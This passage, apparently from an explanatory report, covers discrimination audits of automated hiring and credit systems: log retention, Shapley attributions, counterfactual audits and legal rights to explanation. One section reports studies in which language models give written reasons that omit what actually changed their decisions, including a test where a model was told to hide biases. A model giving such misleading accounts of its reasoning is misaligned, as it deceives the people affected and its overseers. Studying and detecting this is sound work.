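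The deployer should store the input and output of every step under the same application number, with a copy of any web page or document that the system consulted. The draft international standard requires links between related log entries where those links are necessary to manage risk, relevant to the system's purpose and technically feasible. Colorado's law may not cover some of these steps, because it excludes certain tools that only summarise or organise information for a human.

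### Keeping records without keeping everything

Logs may need to be kept for years because an auditor may need data from several rounds of hiring, or years of loan repayments, to detect discrimination. But a full log contains CVs, employment histories and sometimes health information about thousands of people, most of whom the company turned down. EU data protection law prohibits companies from keeping personal data longer than necessary, and the data can leak while it is stored.

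A company can reduce the conflict by keeping different parts of the record for different periods. It could delete the original forms once legal deadlines and the time for claims have passed, and keep coded records of the score, version and outcome for longer. Group labels need a separate, restricted file. The AI Act's provision on sensitive data eventually requires the company to delete these labels, so it should first save tables of results by job, stage, model version and group. A later auditor could use these tables, although a table with only one or two people in a group might identify them.

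A company can delete personal data without breaking a chain of hashes if it stores the data outside the chain. The chain then holds only a hash of each record, calculated with a long random number so that nobody can guess the contents. To erase a record, the company deletes both the record and the random number.

Uneven deletion can also distort the results. An employer might delete rejected applicants' records after six months but keep those of people it hired, leaving mostly successes. Deletion requests from individuals can have a similar effect. If 60 of the 195 women the hospital rejected asked it to delete their records, the log would contain 105 successes among 240 women, or 44%. With the men's records complete, the impact ratio would rise from 0.70 to 0.88, and the hospital would appear to pass the four-fifths rule. To prevent this, the hospital could keep an anonymous count of deleted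 records by job, group and outcome.

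## What explanations can show about discrimination

The hospital's log records that an applicant scored 66, but not why the model gave that score. For the reason, an auditor needs an explanation, and there are four main kinds:

- *A readable model* needs no separate explanation. If a lender takes off 20 points for a missed payment, anyone with the points table can work out where a score came from.
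- *Feature attribution* gives each input a share of the credit or blame for one output, such as "income: minus 10 points".
- *A counterfactual explanation* identifies a change to the inputs that would have changed the decision, such as an extra $15,000 of income.
- *Written reasons* come from language models, which can produce a paragraph of justification along with a decision.

The last three usually concern one decision about one person. Discrimination often becomes visible only across many decisions, so an auditor has to combine explanations with group data.

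### How Shapley values divide a score

The best-known attribution method comes from game theory. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, introduce it with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. An employee's Shapley value is the extra profit that the employee brings, averaged over all the groups of colleagues they might join. In a model, features take the place of employees and the score takes the place of profit:

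Share of feature i = sum, over every set S of other features, of [ |S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! ÷ d! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

Here d is the number of features and |S| is the number of features in the set S. The term v(S) is the average score when the features in S take the applicant's own values and the rest take other people's values. The first bracket is a weight, equal to the probability that exactly the features in S come before i in a random ordering of all the features.

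Suppose a short credit history and high card balances together add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. If the features are added one at a time, the first adds nothing and the second adds 4 points, so each gets 2 points when averaged over both orders.

The shares always add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the average score. A feature that never changes the output gets zero. According to *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), no other attribution method combines these two properties with symmetry and additivity.

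In a linear model, where the score is a weighted sum of the inputs, the formula becomes much simpler:

Share = weight × (applicant's value − average value)

### Accurate explanations of an unequal system

In this invented example, a lender uses income and postcode but never race:

Score = income in thousands of dollars − 20 if the applicant lives in the south of the city

The lender approves scores of 40 or more. One hundred Black people and 100 white people apply. Incomes are the same in both groups, but 80 of the Black applicants live in the south, compared with 20 of the white applicants.

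| Area and income | Score | Decision | Black applicants | White applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North, $65,000 | 65 | Approved | 10 | 40 |
| North, $45,000 | 45 | Approved | 10 | 40 |
| South, $65,000 | 45 | Approved | 40 | 10 |
| South, $45,000 | 25 | Refused | 40 | 10 |

The lender refuses 40% of Black applicants and 10% of white applicants. The approval rates of 60% and 90% give an impact ratio of 0.67.

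The average income is $55,000, half of all applicants live in the south, and the average score is 45. A refused applicant's score of 25 is therefore 20 points below average, and the shares are:

- Income: 1 × (45 − 55) = −10
- Postcode: −20 × (1 − 0.5) = −10
- Race: 0, because it has no weight in the model

All 50 refused applicants get this same explanation, and it is correct for each one. A counterfactual explanation would be just as accurate. The lender would have approved any of them with an income of $60,000 or a northern postcode, but changing their race would have made no difference. Neither explanation shows that 40 of the 50 are Black. An auditor can discover that only by counting outcomes by group.

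Chen and colleagues describe a different version of the Shapley value that does give race a share, but the auditor has to add race to the data. The version above fills in missing features with values from all applicants, while this one uses only values from people who resemble the applicant on the features already filled in.

| Refused applicant | Income | Postcode | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version, any applicant | −10 | −10 | 0 |
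| Second version, Black applicant | −10 | −7 | −3 |
| Second version, white applicant | −10 | −13 | +3 |

Black applicants lose an average of 16 points for their postcodes, compared with 10 for applicants overall. If race is considered before postcode, it lowers the expected score by 6 points. If race is considered after postcode, it adds no information and changes the expected score by 0. The average of the two, −3 points, is the share attributed to race.

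Chen and colleagues suggest that this version may be useful for detecting reliance on a protected characteristic through correlated features. A lender could fairly object that it attributes part of the score to a characteristic the model does not use. It can also miss a disparity. In *Beyond Demographic Parity*, Mougan, State and colleagues (2023) construct a case in which both versions give the protected feature a value of zero. Half of one group scores 1 and half scores −1, while half of the other scores 2 and half scores −2. Both groups average zero, so knowing a person's group does not change their expected score. But with a pass mark of 1.5, half of the second group would pass and nobody in the first would.

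### Finding proxies and errors

Explanations are much more useful when the auditor can compare them across groups. In the lender's data, postcode lowers the score by an average of 6 points for Black applicants and raises it by an average of 6 points for white applicants. Income's average contribution is zero in both groups, so postcode accounts for the whole 12-point gap in average scores. The auditor could have found a disparity from approval rates alone, but not its source.

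Mougan and colleagues automate this comparison by training a second model to predict people's group from their attributions. If its predictions are better than chance, the attributions it relies on point to the features behind the difference. The method can also detect a penalty that another feature offsets in the average scores. If the lender's Black applicants earned $12,000 more than its white applicants on average, the two groups would have equal average scores despite the postcode penalty.

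Postcode is now the obvious input to remove. The lender's score would then depend only on income, and both groups would pass at the same rate whatever the pass mark. Real models are rarely this easy to fix, because other inputs may contain the same information as postcode.

Attributions can also expose mistakes in the data. If the lender recorded a southern applicant's income as $45,000 instead of $65,000, the explanation would list low income as a reason for refusal, and the applicant could spot the error. However, a short list of reasons can leave out the entry that matters. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) gives an example based on the notices US lenders must send to people they refuse. A short credit history and high card balances add 4 points of risk together but nothing alone. Late payments add 3 points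 by themselves, and recent credit applications add 2.5.

The Shapley shares are 3, 2.5, 2 and 2, so a notice with two reasons would list late payments and recent applications. But correcting the card balance alone would lower the risk by 4 points, more than correcting either of the listed factors, and the notice would give an applicant whose balance was wrong no reason to check it.

Testing one change at a time would identify the balance, but it fails when either of two problems is enough to trigger a penalty. Correcting only one then changes nothing, so neither appears to matter. An auditor should therefore also try changing related features together.

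Attribution shows how a model arrived at its prediction, but not whether the model is predicting the right thing. Even a perfect breakdown of the health programme's cost forecasts would not have revealed that cost was the wrong thing to predict.

### Auditing one hiring decision at a time

An auditor can also run a counterfactual test on every past decision. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, proposes a method with three steps:

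1. Score the applicant's real record.
2. Change the protected characteristics and listed proxies to the values of the advantaged group, leave everything else alone, and score the record again.
3. Record the difference in points, and flag the decision if the outcome changes.

The method needs only two queries per applicant. Barach tested it on models trained for the purpose. The main test used census records of 14,653 people and treated an income above $50,000 as a successful application. Barach neutralised sex, race and being over 40, which are protected characteristics rather than subtle proxies.

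Neutralising them changed 8.0% of the decisions. In 0.9% of all cases, the model had rejected a person who would otherwise have passed. A reviewer who read the 5% of decisions with the largest shifts would find 55% of these people, compared with 6% for a reviewer who picked members of disadvantaged groups. That would help a company that can recheck only a few decisions. Barach also reports a detection score of 0.963, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. That score is less impressive than it looks, because Barach defines a biased decision using the same two scores that the method compares.

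The itemised explanations can be incomplete. One woman's score rose from 28.1 to 66.3 after the change, a shift of about 38 points, but the explanation attributes only 21.5 points to sex (9.8), age (7.2) and race (4.5). Barach calculates these items from a simpler linear copy of the model and acknowledges that such a copy can describe a complicated model poorly.

Barach then tried reversing every flagged decision. The impact ratio for women rose from 0.08 to 0.45, and the ratio for non-white people from 0.39 to 0.58, so both still failed the four-fifths rule. Barach attributes the remaining gap to features such as education and working hours, which correlate with sex and race. The published figures also imply that about 0.9% of people would gain a pass and 7.1% would lose one, so the overall pass rate would fall from 12.8% to 6.6%. Barach recommends sending flagged cases to a human reviewer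 instead of correcting them automatically.

The method detects only the influence of features on its list. If the auditor of the postcode lender neutralised only race, no decision would change, but adding postcode to the list would turn all 50 refusals into approvals. To choose the list, the auditor therefore has to judge which causes are legitimate, as in any other causal analysis. In one of the credit simulations by Kareem and Çeliktaş, the lender had declared every route from sex to the decision legitimate. Their measure of causal harm was zero, although the model approved 32.1% of men and 25.5% of women.

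### How reliable attributions are

Attribution methods often give conflicting explanations of the same decision. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used such methods, and 21 of them had often encountered these conflicts. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal under one method and against it under another. The researchers then showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists. In 86% of the responses, participants either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know which explanation to trust.

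Tests of accuracy do not always settle such disputes, because the tests can conflict too. Shanklin and colleagues describe one test that keeps only the features named in an explanation and checks whether the model gives the same output, and another that removes those features and checks whether the output changes. If either of two missed payments is enough for a refusal, an explanation that names only one passes the first test and fails the second. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the auditor has to choose a test that suits the explanation's purpose and justify that choice.

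An explanation also depends on what a person is compared with. In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026), credit-card borrowing became the main reason for a refusal when the applicant was compared with approved applicants who had more similar records of late payment. In an example from Chen and colleagues, being male contributes either 0 or −10 points to the same prediction, depending only on whether the programmer coded men as 0 or 1. This happens because the method compares each person with a record full of zeros. An audit report should name the comparison group and explain why it is appropriate.

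Even a consistent method can give unstable results for correlated features. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of such features can simultaneously reflect the model, stay the same when the developer retrains it, and put every feature in order. A developer who retrains a model with a different random starting point may find that income has replaced postcode as the most important feature. The researchers found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets.

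The problem is worst when the features are almost equally important. In a test with two features correlated at 0.9, their ranking reversed in about half of comparisons between retrained models when the features had equal effects. It never reversed when the effects were 1.10 and 0.90. Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the attributions of at least 25 retrained models and reporting ties where the order remains unclear.

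They also conclude that auditing a single model for proxies can be no more reliable than a coin flip. That is a fair warning about general claims that a type of model relies on postcode, but it is less relevant to someone a particular model has already refused. If that version relied on postcode and the next one relies on income, the first explanation may have been correct, and the two versions may refuse different people. The auditor should therefore explain the version that made the decision.

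Written summaries of attributions can add further errors. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) examines a credit model in which income pushed the prediction in the same direction for only 53% of applicants. This variation may be reasonable, since the same income can be ample for a small loan and too low for a large one. But an auditor cannot conclude from one applicant's explanation that a higher income generally helps or hurts applicants.

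Owners can also produce innocent-looking explanations for discriminatory models, so an auditor should generate explanations independently where access allows.

### Whether explanations help people notice bias

Companies often expect a human reviewer to catch unfair recommendations with the help of an explanation. Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, tested this expectation with 350 people who judged whether borrowers would repay small loans on time. The researchers deliberately biased the models, which approved 40% of women and 60% of men in the cases shown. Some models used gender directly, while others used the borrower's university, so that attending a women's college acted as a proxy for gender. Some participants also saw a chart of how much each feature had contributed to the model's prediction.

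The charts helped people recognise unfairness when they showed gender, but not when the bias came through the university. In both cases, people who saw charts approved fewer women than people who did not. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the explanations may have helped people rationalise the model's recommendations.

Telling participants only that the model was biased, without showing them charts, had no significant effect. When participants saw the charts and also learned about the bias and which universities were women's colleges, they noticed the unfairness more often and made fairer decisions. A reviewer therefore needs to know which features correlate with membership in a protected group, as well as how much each feature contributed.

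A later experiment's results appear more encouraging but are doubtful. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people to grant or refuse parole in three conditions: alone, with AI advice, and with advice plus a display of the model's overall ethnic bias. The advice and displays were simulated. Participants' decisions about Black and white candidates differed least with the bias display, which the researchers interpret as an improvement in fairness.

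However, each participant made 8 decisions alone, 16 with advice and 32 with the display. The researchers measured the size of each person's gap regardless of its direction, and chance produces larger gaps when there are fewer decisions. The last column shows what the average gap would have been if everyone had decided by tossing a coin.

| Condition | Decisions per person | Average racial gap in refusals | Gap from coin tosses |
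|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 8 | 27.1 points | 27.3 points |
| AI advice | 16 | 18.8 points | 19.6 points |
| AI advice and bias display | 32 | 14.4 points | 14.0 points |

Daish and colleagues ran a simulation beforehand and concluded that the number of decisions would not distort the results. But the observed gaps are so close to what coin tosses would produce that chance could explain almost all of the improvement. Participants were also right only about 60% of the time in every condition.

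### Reasons written by language models

A language model's written reasons for a decision can omit what actually changed the answer, even if they read like a record of how the model reached it. Turpin and colleagues demonstrated this in 2023 by arranging the examples in a prompt so that the correct option was always A. Models then leaned towards A but gave other reasons for their choice.

In *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues looked for the same problem in decisions about jobs, loans and university places. They used one language model to suggest factors that might affect the decisions and to write two versions of each application, one with the factor and one without. They then tested seven 2025 models on up to 2,500 applications per task. They counted a factor as unmentioned if it had a statistically significant effect but the model cited it in no more than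 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

In one test, researchers added a sentence about religion to loan applications. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than those from the majority religion, but cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where its decision changed. For one pair of applications, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem in one version and acceptable in the other.

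Five of the seven models favoured women in hiring although their explanations did not mention this, and all the unmentioned effects of race or gender favoured women or minority groups. Three models also favoured loan applicants by 2 to 5 points when their applications suggested good English, and language can be a proxy for national origin.

To check the method, Arcuschin and colleagues instructed a model to apply certain biases without mentioning them in its reasoning. The method found 85% of these hidden biases. It can miss a factor that nobody thinks to test, and it does not detect when a model cites a proxy instead of the protected characteristic. An unmentioned factor may also be a legitimate reason for a decision.

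A model that openly discusses race or gender is not necessarily fairer. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned demographic factors much more often than the other models, sometimes dismissing them and sometimes citing them as a reason to admit a student. An answer can also be biased when the reasoning looks neutral. *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* (Rajwal, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured 11 kinds of bias in five models and mostly found correlations below 0.6 between bias in the reasoning and bias in the answer.

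An auditor should treat a model's written reasons as claims to test. If the stated reason for rejecting an applicant is lack of experience, the auditor can add experience to the application and see whether the decision changes. The auditor can also change only the applicant's name and check whether the stated reason changes.

Researchers with access to a model's weights can also test whether its internal representations of race and gender affect its decisions. Karvonen and Marks found hiring gaps when they added realistic company details to prompts. They then identified patterns of internal activity that represented race and gender, and neutralising these patterns reduced the gaps. Arcuschin and colleagues cite this as confirmation that the internal representations cause such biases. For an auditor, this kind of experiment is better evidence than a model's written reasons, because it can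 show that a characteristic affected decisions even when those reasons omit it. But it requires much more than query access, and it does not identify which detail on a CV suggested the applicant's race.

### The case for readable models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that organisations should stop trying to explain opaque models in high-stakes decisions and use readable ones instead. A separate explanation simplifies the model, so it must be wrong in some cases; if it were always right, it could replace the model. Rudin also argued that readable models are often about as accurate as opaque ones on structured data such as credit records.

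One reply is that complex models often perform better, as Krishna and colleagues note, especially on material such as free text or images. They also cite an experiment in which supposedly readable models made people worse at detecting and correcting errors. The loan experiment by Goyal and colleagues also used simple models, with charts taken directly from the models' weights, but participants still failed to recognise the women's colleges as a proxy.

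A readable model is probably more useful to an auditor than to an individual applicant or reviewer. The postcode lender's model fits on one line and still refuses Black applicants four times as often as white applicants. But an auditor with that line and the applicants' records can calculate exactly how many refusals the postcode penalty causes in each group, without choosing between attribution methods. For structured data, a lender that prefers an opaque model should have to show how much accuracy it would lose by switching to a readable one.

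## The right to an explanation and the claim of trade secrecy

The postcode lender could explain any refusal in one sentence, since its whole model fits on one line. It might still decline to explain, arguing that a competitor could copy the model. Several laws now give people some right to an explanation of an automated decision, and most of them also protect trade secrets. When the two conflict in the European Union, a court or regulator examines the disputed material and decides what the person may see, while in the United States the person usually has to sue first.

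### Who has to explain what

Suppose the hospital's software rejects an applicant who scored 66, and no human reads the form. What the applicant can demand depends on where they live. If they had applied for a loan instead, US federal law would also help.

| Law | Decisions it covers | What the person can get |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Significant decisions made solely by automated means | Meaningful information about the logic involved |
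| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Significant decisions based on most kinds of high-risk system | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Refusals of credit | The specific main reasons |
| Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189, from January 2027 | Adverse decisions that software materially influenced | A description of the decision and the software's role, and a route to human review |

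The relevant rules in the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, cover only solely automated decisions. Many companies could avoid these rules by having an employee click "confirm", but the EU's Court of Justice narrowed that gap in December 2023. Its *SCHUFA* ruling held that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Article 86 of the AI Act also covers decisions in which a human takes a real part, but it applies only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, and only where other EU law does not already provide a right to an explanation. The main high-risk duties have been postponed to December 2027, so people may struggle to use Article 86 before then.

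US federal law has no general right to an explanation. A lender that refuses credit must give its specific reasons or tell the applicant how to ask for them, and it cannot simply cite its internal standards or a failing score. If the lender relied on a credit score, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to disclose the score and the main factors behind it. A rejected job applicant has no comparable right unless the employer used a background report from an outside company.

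### Colorado's change of course

Colorado passed a much more ambitious law in 2024. It would have required vendors and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, but it never took effect. On 14 May 2026 the governor signed Senate Bill 26-189, which replaced it. As the law firm Davis Polk points out, the new act omits the duty of reasonable care, the impact assessments and the mandatory risk-management programmes. It relies instead on notice, explanation and human review.

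Hospitals are exempt from most of the act because federal health privacy law covers them, but the exemption does not extend to hiring. The hospital would therefore have to take three steps:

1. *Before using the software*, it tells applicants about it. A prominent public notice is enough.
2. *Within 30 days of a rejection*, it describes the decision and the software's role in plain language. It also explains how to ask for the software's name, version and vendor, and for the types and sources of personal data it used.
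3. *On request*, it explains how to obtain and correct inaccurate data, and offers human review "to the extent commercially reasonable".

An applicant could correct a wrong employment date but not the score of 66, because the right to correction excludes scores and predictions. The act does not expressly require the hospital to explain why the software gave that score. The attorney general's draft rules of August 2026 would require the principal reasons for the outcome. These would have to be specific, as lenders' reasons for refusing a loan already must be. Fisher Phillips (2026), a law firm for employers, warns that employers could not use a tool in Colorado if its vendor cannot supply those reasons. The attorney general has until 1 January 2027 to adopt final rules.

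The hospital can withhold a trade secret if it tells the applicant that it has withheld something, and the vendor can withhold information from the hospital on similar terms. The hospital might then truthfully say that it does not know why the applicant scored 66. No court or official checks the claim of secrecy at that point. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually allow 60 days to fix a violation that can be fixed, unless it was knowing or repeated. The Colorado General Assembly budgeted $46,190 and four-tenths of a full-time post for the first year.

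Compliance with the act is no defence to a discrimination claim. A company that gave every notice on time could still face a claim if its software rejected women at twice the rate of men. A court would divide liability between the vendor and the deployer according to their relative fault, and neither can use a contract to make the other pay for its own discrimination. A deployer therefore has a reason to demand test results before it signs, although the act does not require anyone to run the tests.

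A company owes an explanation only if its software "materially influenced" the decision. The attorney general's interim draft of October 2026 would presume influence if the reviewer saw the software's output and the decision was consistent with it. The employer could rebut the presumption by showing, for example, that the reviewer independently examined substantial information. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, that the presumption confuses correlation with causation, since a trained reviewer may reach the same conclusion independently. A reviewer may do so, but the employer holds the evidence about how its reviewers work, and without a presumption the applicant would have to prove what happened inside the employer's office.

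California's new privacy rules also apply from 1 January 2027. They cover less software, because the system must substantially replace human decision-making, but they give people stronger rights. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that a person can learn the output, the parameters that generated it and how the business used it. Businesses must also offer an opt-out or a human appeal. One exception covers software used solely to assess whether someone can do a job, provided that it works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. An employer that relies on this exception will need evidence that its software meets the condition, most obviously from a discrimination audit.

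### The phone contract that cost 10 euros a month

The leading ruling on the GDPR's right to an explanation is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. A mobile phone operator had refused an Austrian customer, identified only as CK, a contract at 10 euros a month. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by the company now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which had found CK not creditworthy enough.

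Austria's data protection authority ordered the company to explain the logic of the assessment. The company challenged the order, claiming that trade secrecy excused it from giving CK any more information. It had already sent a score and stated that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court found this insufficient, and its decision became final. But Vienna's city council, which was responsible for enforcing the decision, concluded that the company had done enough, although it had provided nothing further.

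CK then went to Vienna's Administrative Court, which found clear signs that the company's account was untrue. The company had shown CK a score that indicated very good credit, but the refusal was based on an assessment that CK could not afford 10 euros a month.

The Vienna court appointed an expert to work out what CK would need in order to understand and check the result. The expert's list had five items:

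- the personal data the company had used, such as date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula
- the value CK received for each factor
- the intervals within which different data received the same value
- scores that the same calculation had produced during the six months before and after CK's

The last item was meant to let CK test whether the explanation was accurate, but the scores belonged to other people. The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice how much of this the GDPR required, and what should happen if the material included trade secrets or other people's data.

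On 27 February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled that people have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so a company cannot simply hand over a complex formula or a description of every step, and the system's complexity does not excuse it from explaining. The person must be able to understand which of their data the system used and how. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result. For the hospital's applicant, such an explanation might be that an unbroken employment record would have raised the score from 66 to 74.

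The words "actually applied" matter most for CK because Dun & Bradstreet must explain the calculation that produced the refusal, not a different one. If the Vienna court confirms that the two assessments differed, the company must explain the difference.

The Court of Justice ruled that a company does not have to give the person everything, but cannot decide for itself what to withhold. If the company believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the disputed material to the competent authority or court, which weighs the interests in that case. The GDPR does not allow a blanket rule like the Austrian law that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake.

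The ruling came more than five years after the Austrian decision that CK was trying to enforce, and it left the Vienna court to determine what CK should receive. According to an article on Mondaq, a site for legal commentary, the ruling is likely to lead to disputes over when and how companies should involve an authority, and to a heavier workload for the authorities.

The ruling helps a discrimination audit most with individual inputs. A person who learns that the score used their sex has evidence of possible disparate treatment, and one who learns that it used their postcode can investigate it as a proxy. But one explanation cannot show how women as a group fared. The expert's fifth item could have begun to show this, since a year of scores linked to sex or age would let an auditor compare groups. Under the ruling, a company that objects to releasing such records must show them to a court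 or authority, which need not pass them on to the person.

### What American courts have opened to inspection

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered a challenge to the use of COMPAS, the tool ProPublica audited, in sentencing. A judge had referred to Eric Loomis's COMPAS scores when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis could see the scores and check the answers and public records behind them, but he could not see how the tool weighted this information because the vendor treated its method as a trade secret. The court upheld the sentence. It ruled that judges could consider the scores if they did not treat them as decisive, and that reports containing the scores must carry written warnings, including about the method's secrecy and doubts over how the tool classifies minority offenders.

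A warning does not help a judge estimate the size of an error. ProPublica had published its comparison of Black and white defendants less than two months earlier, without access to the formula. The secret formula Loomis wanted would have helped explain an individual score, but it was not needed to measure the racial disparity.

Houston's school district used secret software from SAS to rate teachers by their pupils' test results, and could dismiss those with low ratings. In 2017 a federal court allowed the teachers' due process claim to go to trial because they had no meaningful way to check their ratings. Their expert had seen far more of the computer code than any teacher could, and still could not reproduce the ratings. The judge did not order SAS to publish its method. He reasoned that if a public body's secret algorithm denies people due process, the remedy is to stop the policy and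 leave the secret intact. The district later settled and agreed not to use such ratings to dismiss teachers as long as the ratings could not be verified.

That remedy is attractive because the company keeps its secret but the government can no longer rely on it. However, the remedy would not help someone a private employer rejected, because the constitutional guarantee of due process binds only public bodies.

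Applicants to private employers have to use other laws. In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's hiring platform and was rejected every time. He and other applicants allege that Workday's screening software discriminated against them. In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed people to join the age discrimination claim as a group, and more than 15,000 have done so.

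The plaintiffs asked for the code, results and underlying data of Workday's own bias tests, according to the law firm Houston Harbaugh. On 29 May 2026 a magistrate judge refused the request because of attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential legal advice, not because of trade secrecy. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that Workday's lawyers had curated the data and used the results.

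Legal privilege is harder for an auditor to overcome than trade secrecy. US courts often let the other side's lawyers and experts inspect trade secrets under an order not to disclose them, but they normally can't see privileged material. A company could therefore have its lawyers run frank private tests while it commissions a narrower audit for publication. However, if the company cites a favourable privileged test in its defence, it risks having to disclose the rest. Privilege also does not normally cover business records that exist independently of legal advice, such as the applications and scores. The plaintiffs still have to obtain those records, and the same order limited the disclosure of applicant data.

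*Mobley v. Workday Is a Warning About Opaque AI, Not AI Itself* (Flanagan, 2026), published by a company that sells recruitment training, reports that the court ordered Workday to hand over a list of the companies that use its AI hiring tools. Applicants can use such a list to identify which employers hold relevant records.

On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the judge to break up the age group and to reject nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday argues that it made none of the hiring decisions, that the three features at issue came from two different companies, and that each customer chooses whether to switch them on and how to configure them. It also argues that there is no evidence that its AI scored the people who joined.

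Some of this is fair, because pooling hundreds of employers with different settings can hide or create a disparity, as in any audit. But rejected applicants cannot tell whether an employer had switched a feature on. Only the records of the vendor and its customers can show who received a score, so an applicant may need disclosure to prove that they belong in the case.

The plaintiffs in *Kistler v. Eightfold*, a suit filed in California in January 2026, brought a claim that does not require proof of discrimination. They argue that Eightfold, which rates how well applicants match a job, produces consumer reports under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, much as a background-check company does. If they are right, an employer would have to give applicants a copy of the report before rejecting them because of it, and applicants could dispute errors. The Act lets reporting agencies leave risk scores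 and predictors out of the file they show people on request, so the employer's copy would probably reveal more. But each applicant would receive only one report, so someone would have to collect many of them to compare groups.

### The companies' reasons for secrecy

Colorado's interim draft would let people see their own scores. Crenshaw objects that someone could use a disclosed score to reverse-engineer a company's model. The risk is real for a simple model. If two of the postcode lender's applicants had the same income but lived in different parts of the city, they could compare scores and discover the 20-point penalty. Recovering the full formula for a score that adds up 30 weighted inputs takes 31 suitably varied records, and a more complex model would take far more.

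To copy a model, a competitor would need people to share their records as well as their scores, so copying would be slower than the objection implies. Lenders have had to disclose credit scores to refused borrowers for years, and this has not destroyed the market for credit scoring. In the lender's case, applicants would discover the fact that causes the racial disparity, and the lender's interest in keeping that fact secret deserves little weight.

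The risk of gaming is a stronger objection to publishing detailed criteria. If the hospital announced that it awards points for unbroken employment, some applicants would stretch their job dates to cover a gap. The hospital could check references, but checks cost money, and some criteria are hard to verify. The objection doesn't apply to publishing selection rates, because an applicant can't use the fact that 35% of women passed to improve their own score.

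Companies also cite other people's privacy, as in the Austrian case, and security. On security, Colorado's act does not require explanations that would compromise legally required fraud-prevention programmes. This exemption is sensible for the warning signs a bank looks for, since a fraudster who knew them could avoid them. But a fraud system can also flag one ethnic group far more often than another, and a table of flags by group would not help a fraudster avoid detection. Privacy can likewise justify withholding individual records from the public, but it seldom justifies withholding totals for large groups.

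All of these objections are weaker when the recipient is an auditor bound by confidentiality. A company that raises the same objection to disclosure to an auditor as to the public should have to explain what harm the auditor could do.

### Inspecting a system in confidence

A court can examine a trade secret without making it public. The EU's trade secrets directive, which the Court of Justice quotes, lets judges in certain proceedings restrict access to documents and hearings to a small circle that must include at least one person from each side and their lawyers. This protects the applicant better than a process in which only the judge sees the file, because someone on the applicant's side can challenge the company's account. But judges rarely have the skills to test a model themselves, so they need an expert, as the Vienna court did. The process is also slow, and it starts only after someone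 has complained.

Regulators can act without waiting for a lawsuit. Under the GDPR, data protection authorities can demand all the personal data and other information they need for their work, and their staff have a duty of professional secrecy. A regulator can therefore compare thousands of decisions that no single applicant could obtain. But it needs enough staff and the will to investigate, and an authority that must also settle secrecy disputes case by case will have less time for such work.

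A contract can give an auditor quicker and deeper access, but the company can refuse to sign or offer poor terms. The pymetrics agreement let researchers publish negative findings without a company veto. Upstart's monitor also published its reports, but without the impact ratios. A right to publish is therefore not enough, and the contract should list the results that the auditor will publish whatever they are, including the number of people and the selection rate in each group. The company can have a fixed period to remove code or customer names, and an outsider can settle disagreements. The company should also keep the data, under seal if necessary, so that a second auditor can check the first one's work.

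### What a cryptographic proof establishes

A vendor can also use a zero-knowledge proof to prove a statement about a secret model without showing the model to anyone. For the hospital's software, this would work roughly as follows.

1. The vendor publishes a commitment to its model, a code similar to the hashes used to protect logs. It reveals nothing about the model, but the vendor cannot later substitute another one.
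2. An outsider chooses a set of test applications with group labels.
3. The vendor runs the committed model on them, calculates the impact ratio, and produces a proof that the result is at least 0.8.
4. The auditor's software checks the proof against the commitment and the test set.

In one common design, the vendor turns the whole calculation into an equation between two polynomials, which are sums of powers of a variable. The two sides are identical if every step is correct. If the vendor cheated on a step, they differ, and two different polynomials of degree *d* can agree at no more than *d* points. After the vendor has committed to both sides, the auditor checks whether they agree at one random point.

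Suppose the polynomials have a degree of a million and the auditor picks a point at random from 2 billion billion. The chance that a false calculation passes is at most the degree divided by the number of points, or one in two trillion. The vendor mixes random numbers into the polynomials, so their values at the chosen point reveal nothing about the model.

Such a proof is much stronger than a vendor's promise, but here it proves only that one model achieved a ratio of at least 0.8 on one labelled set of applications. The actual applicants may differ from that set, and the labels may be wrong. A valid proof for one pass mark is also irrelevant to an employer that uses a stricter one.

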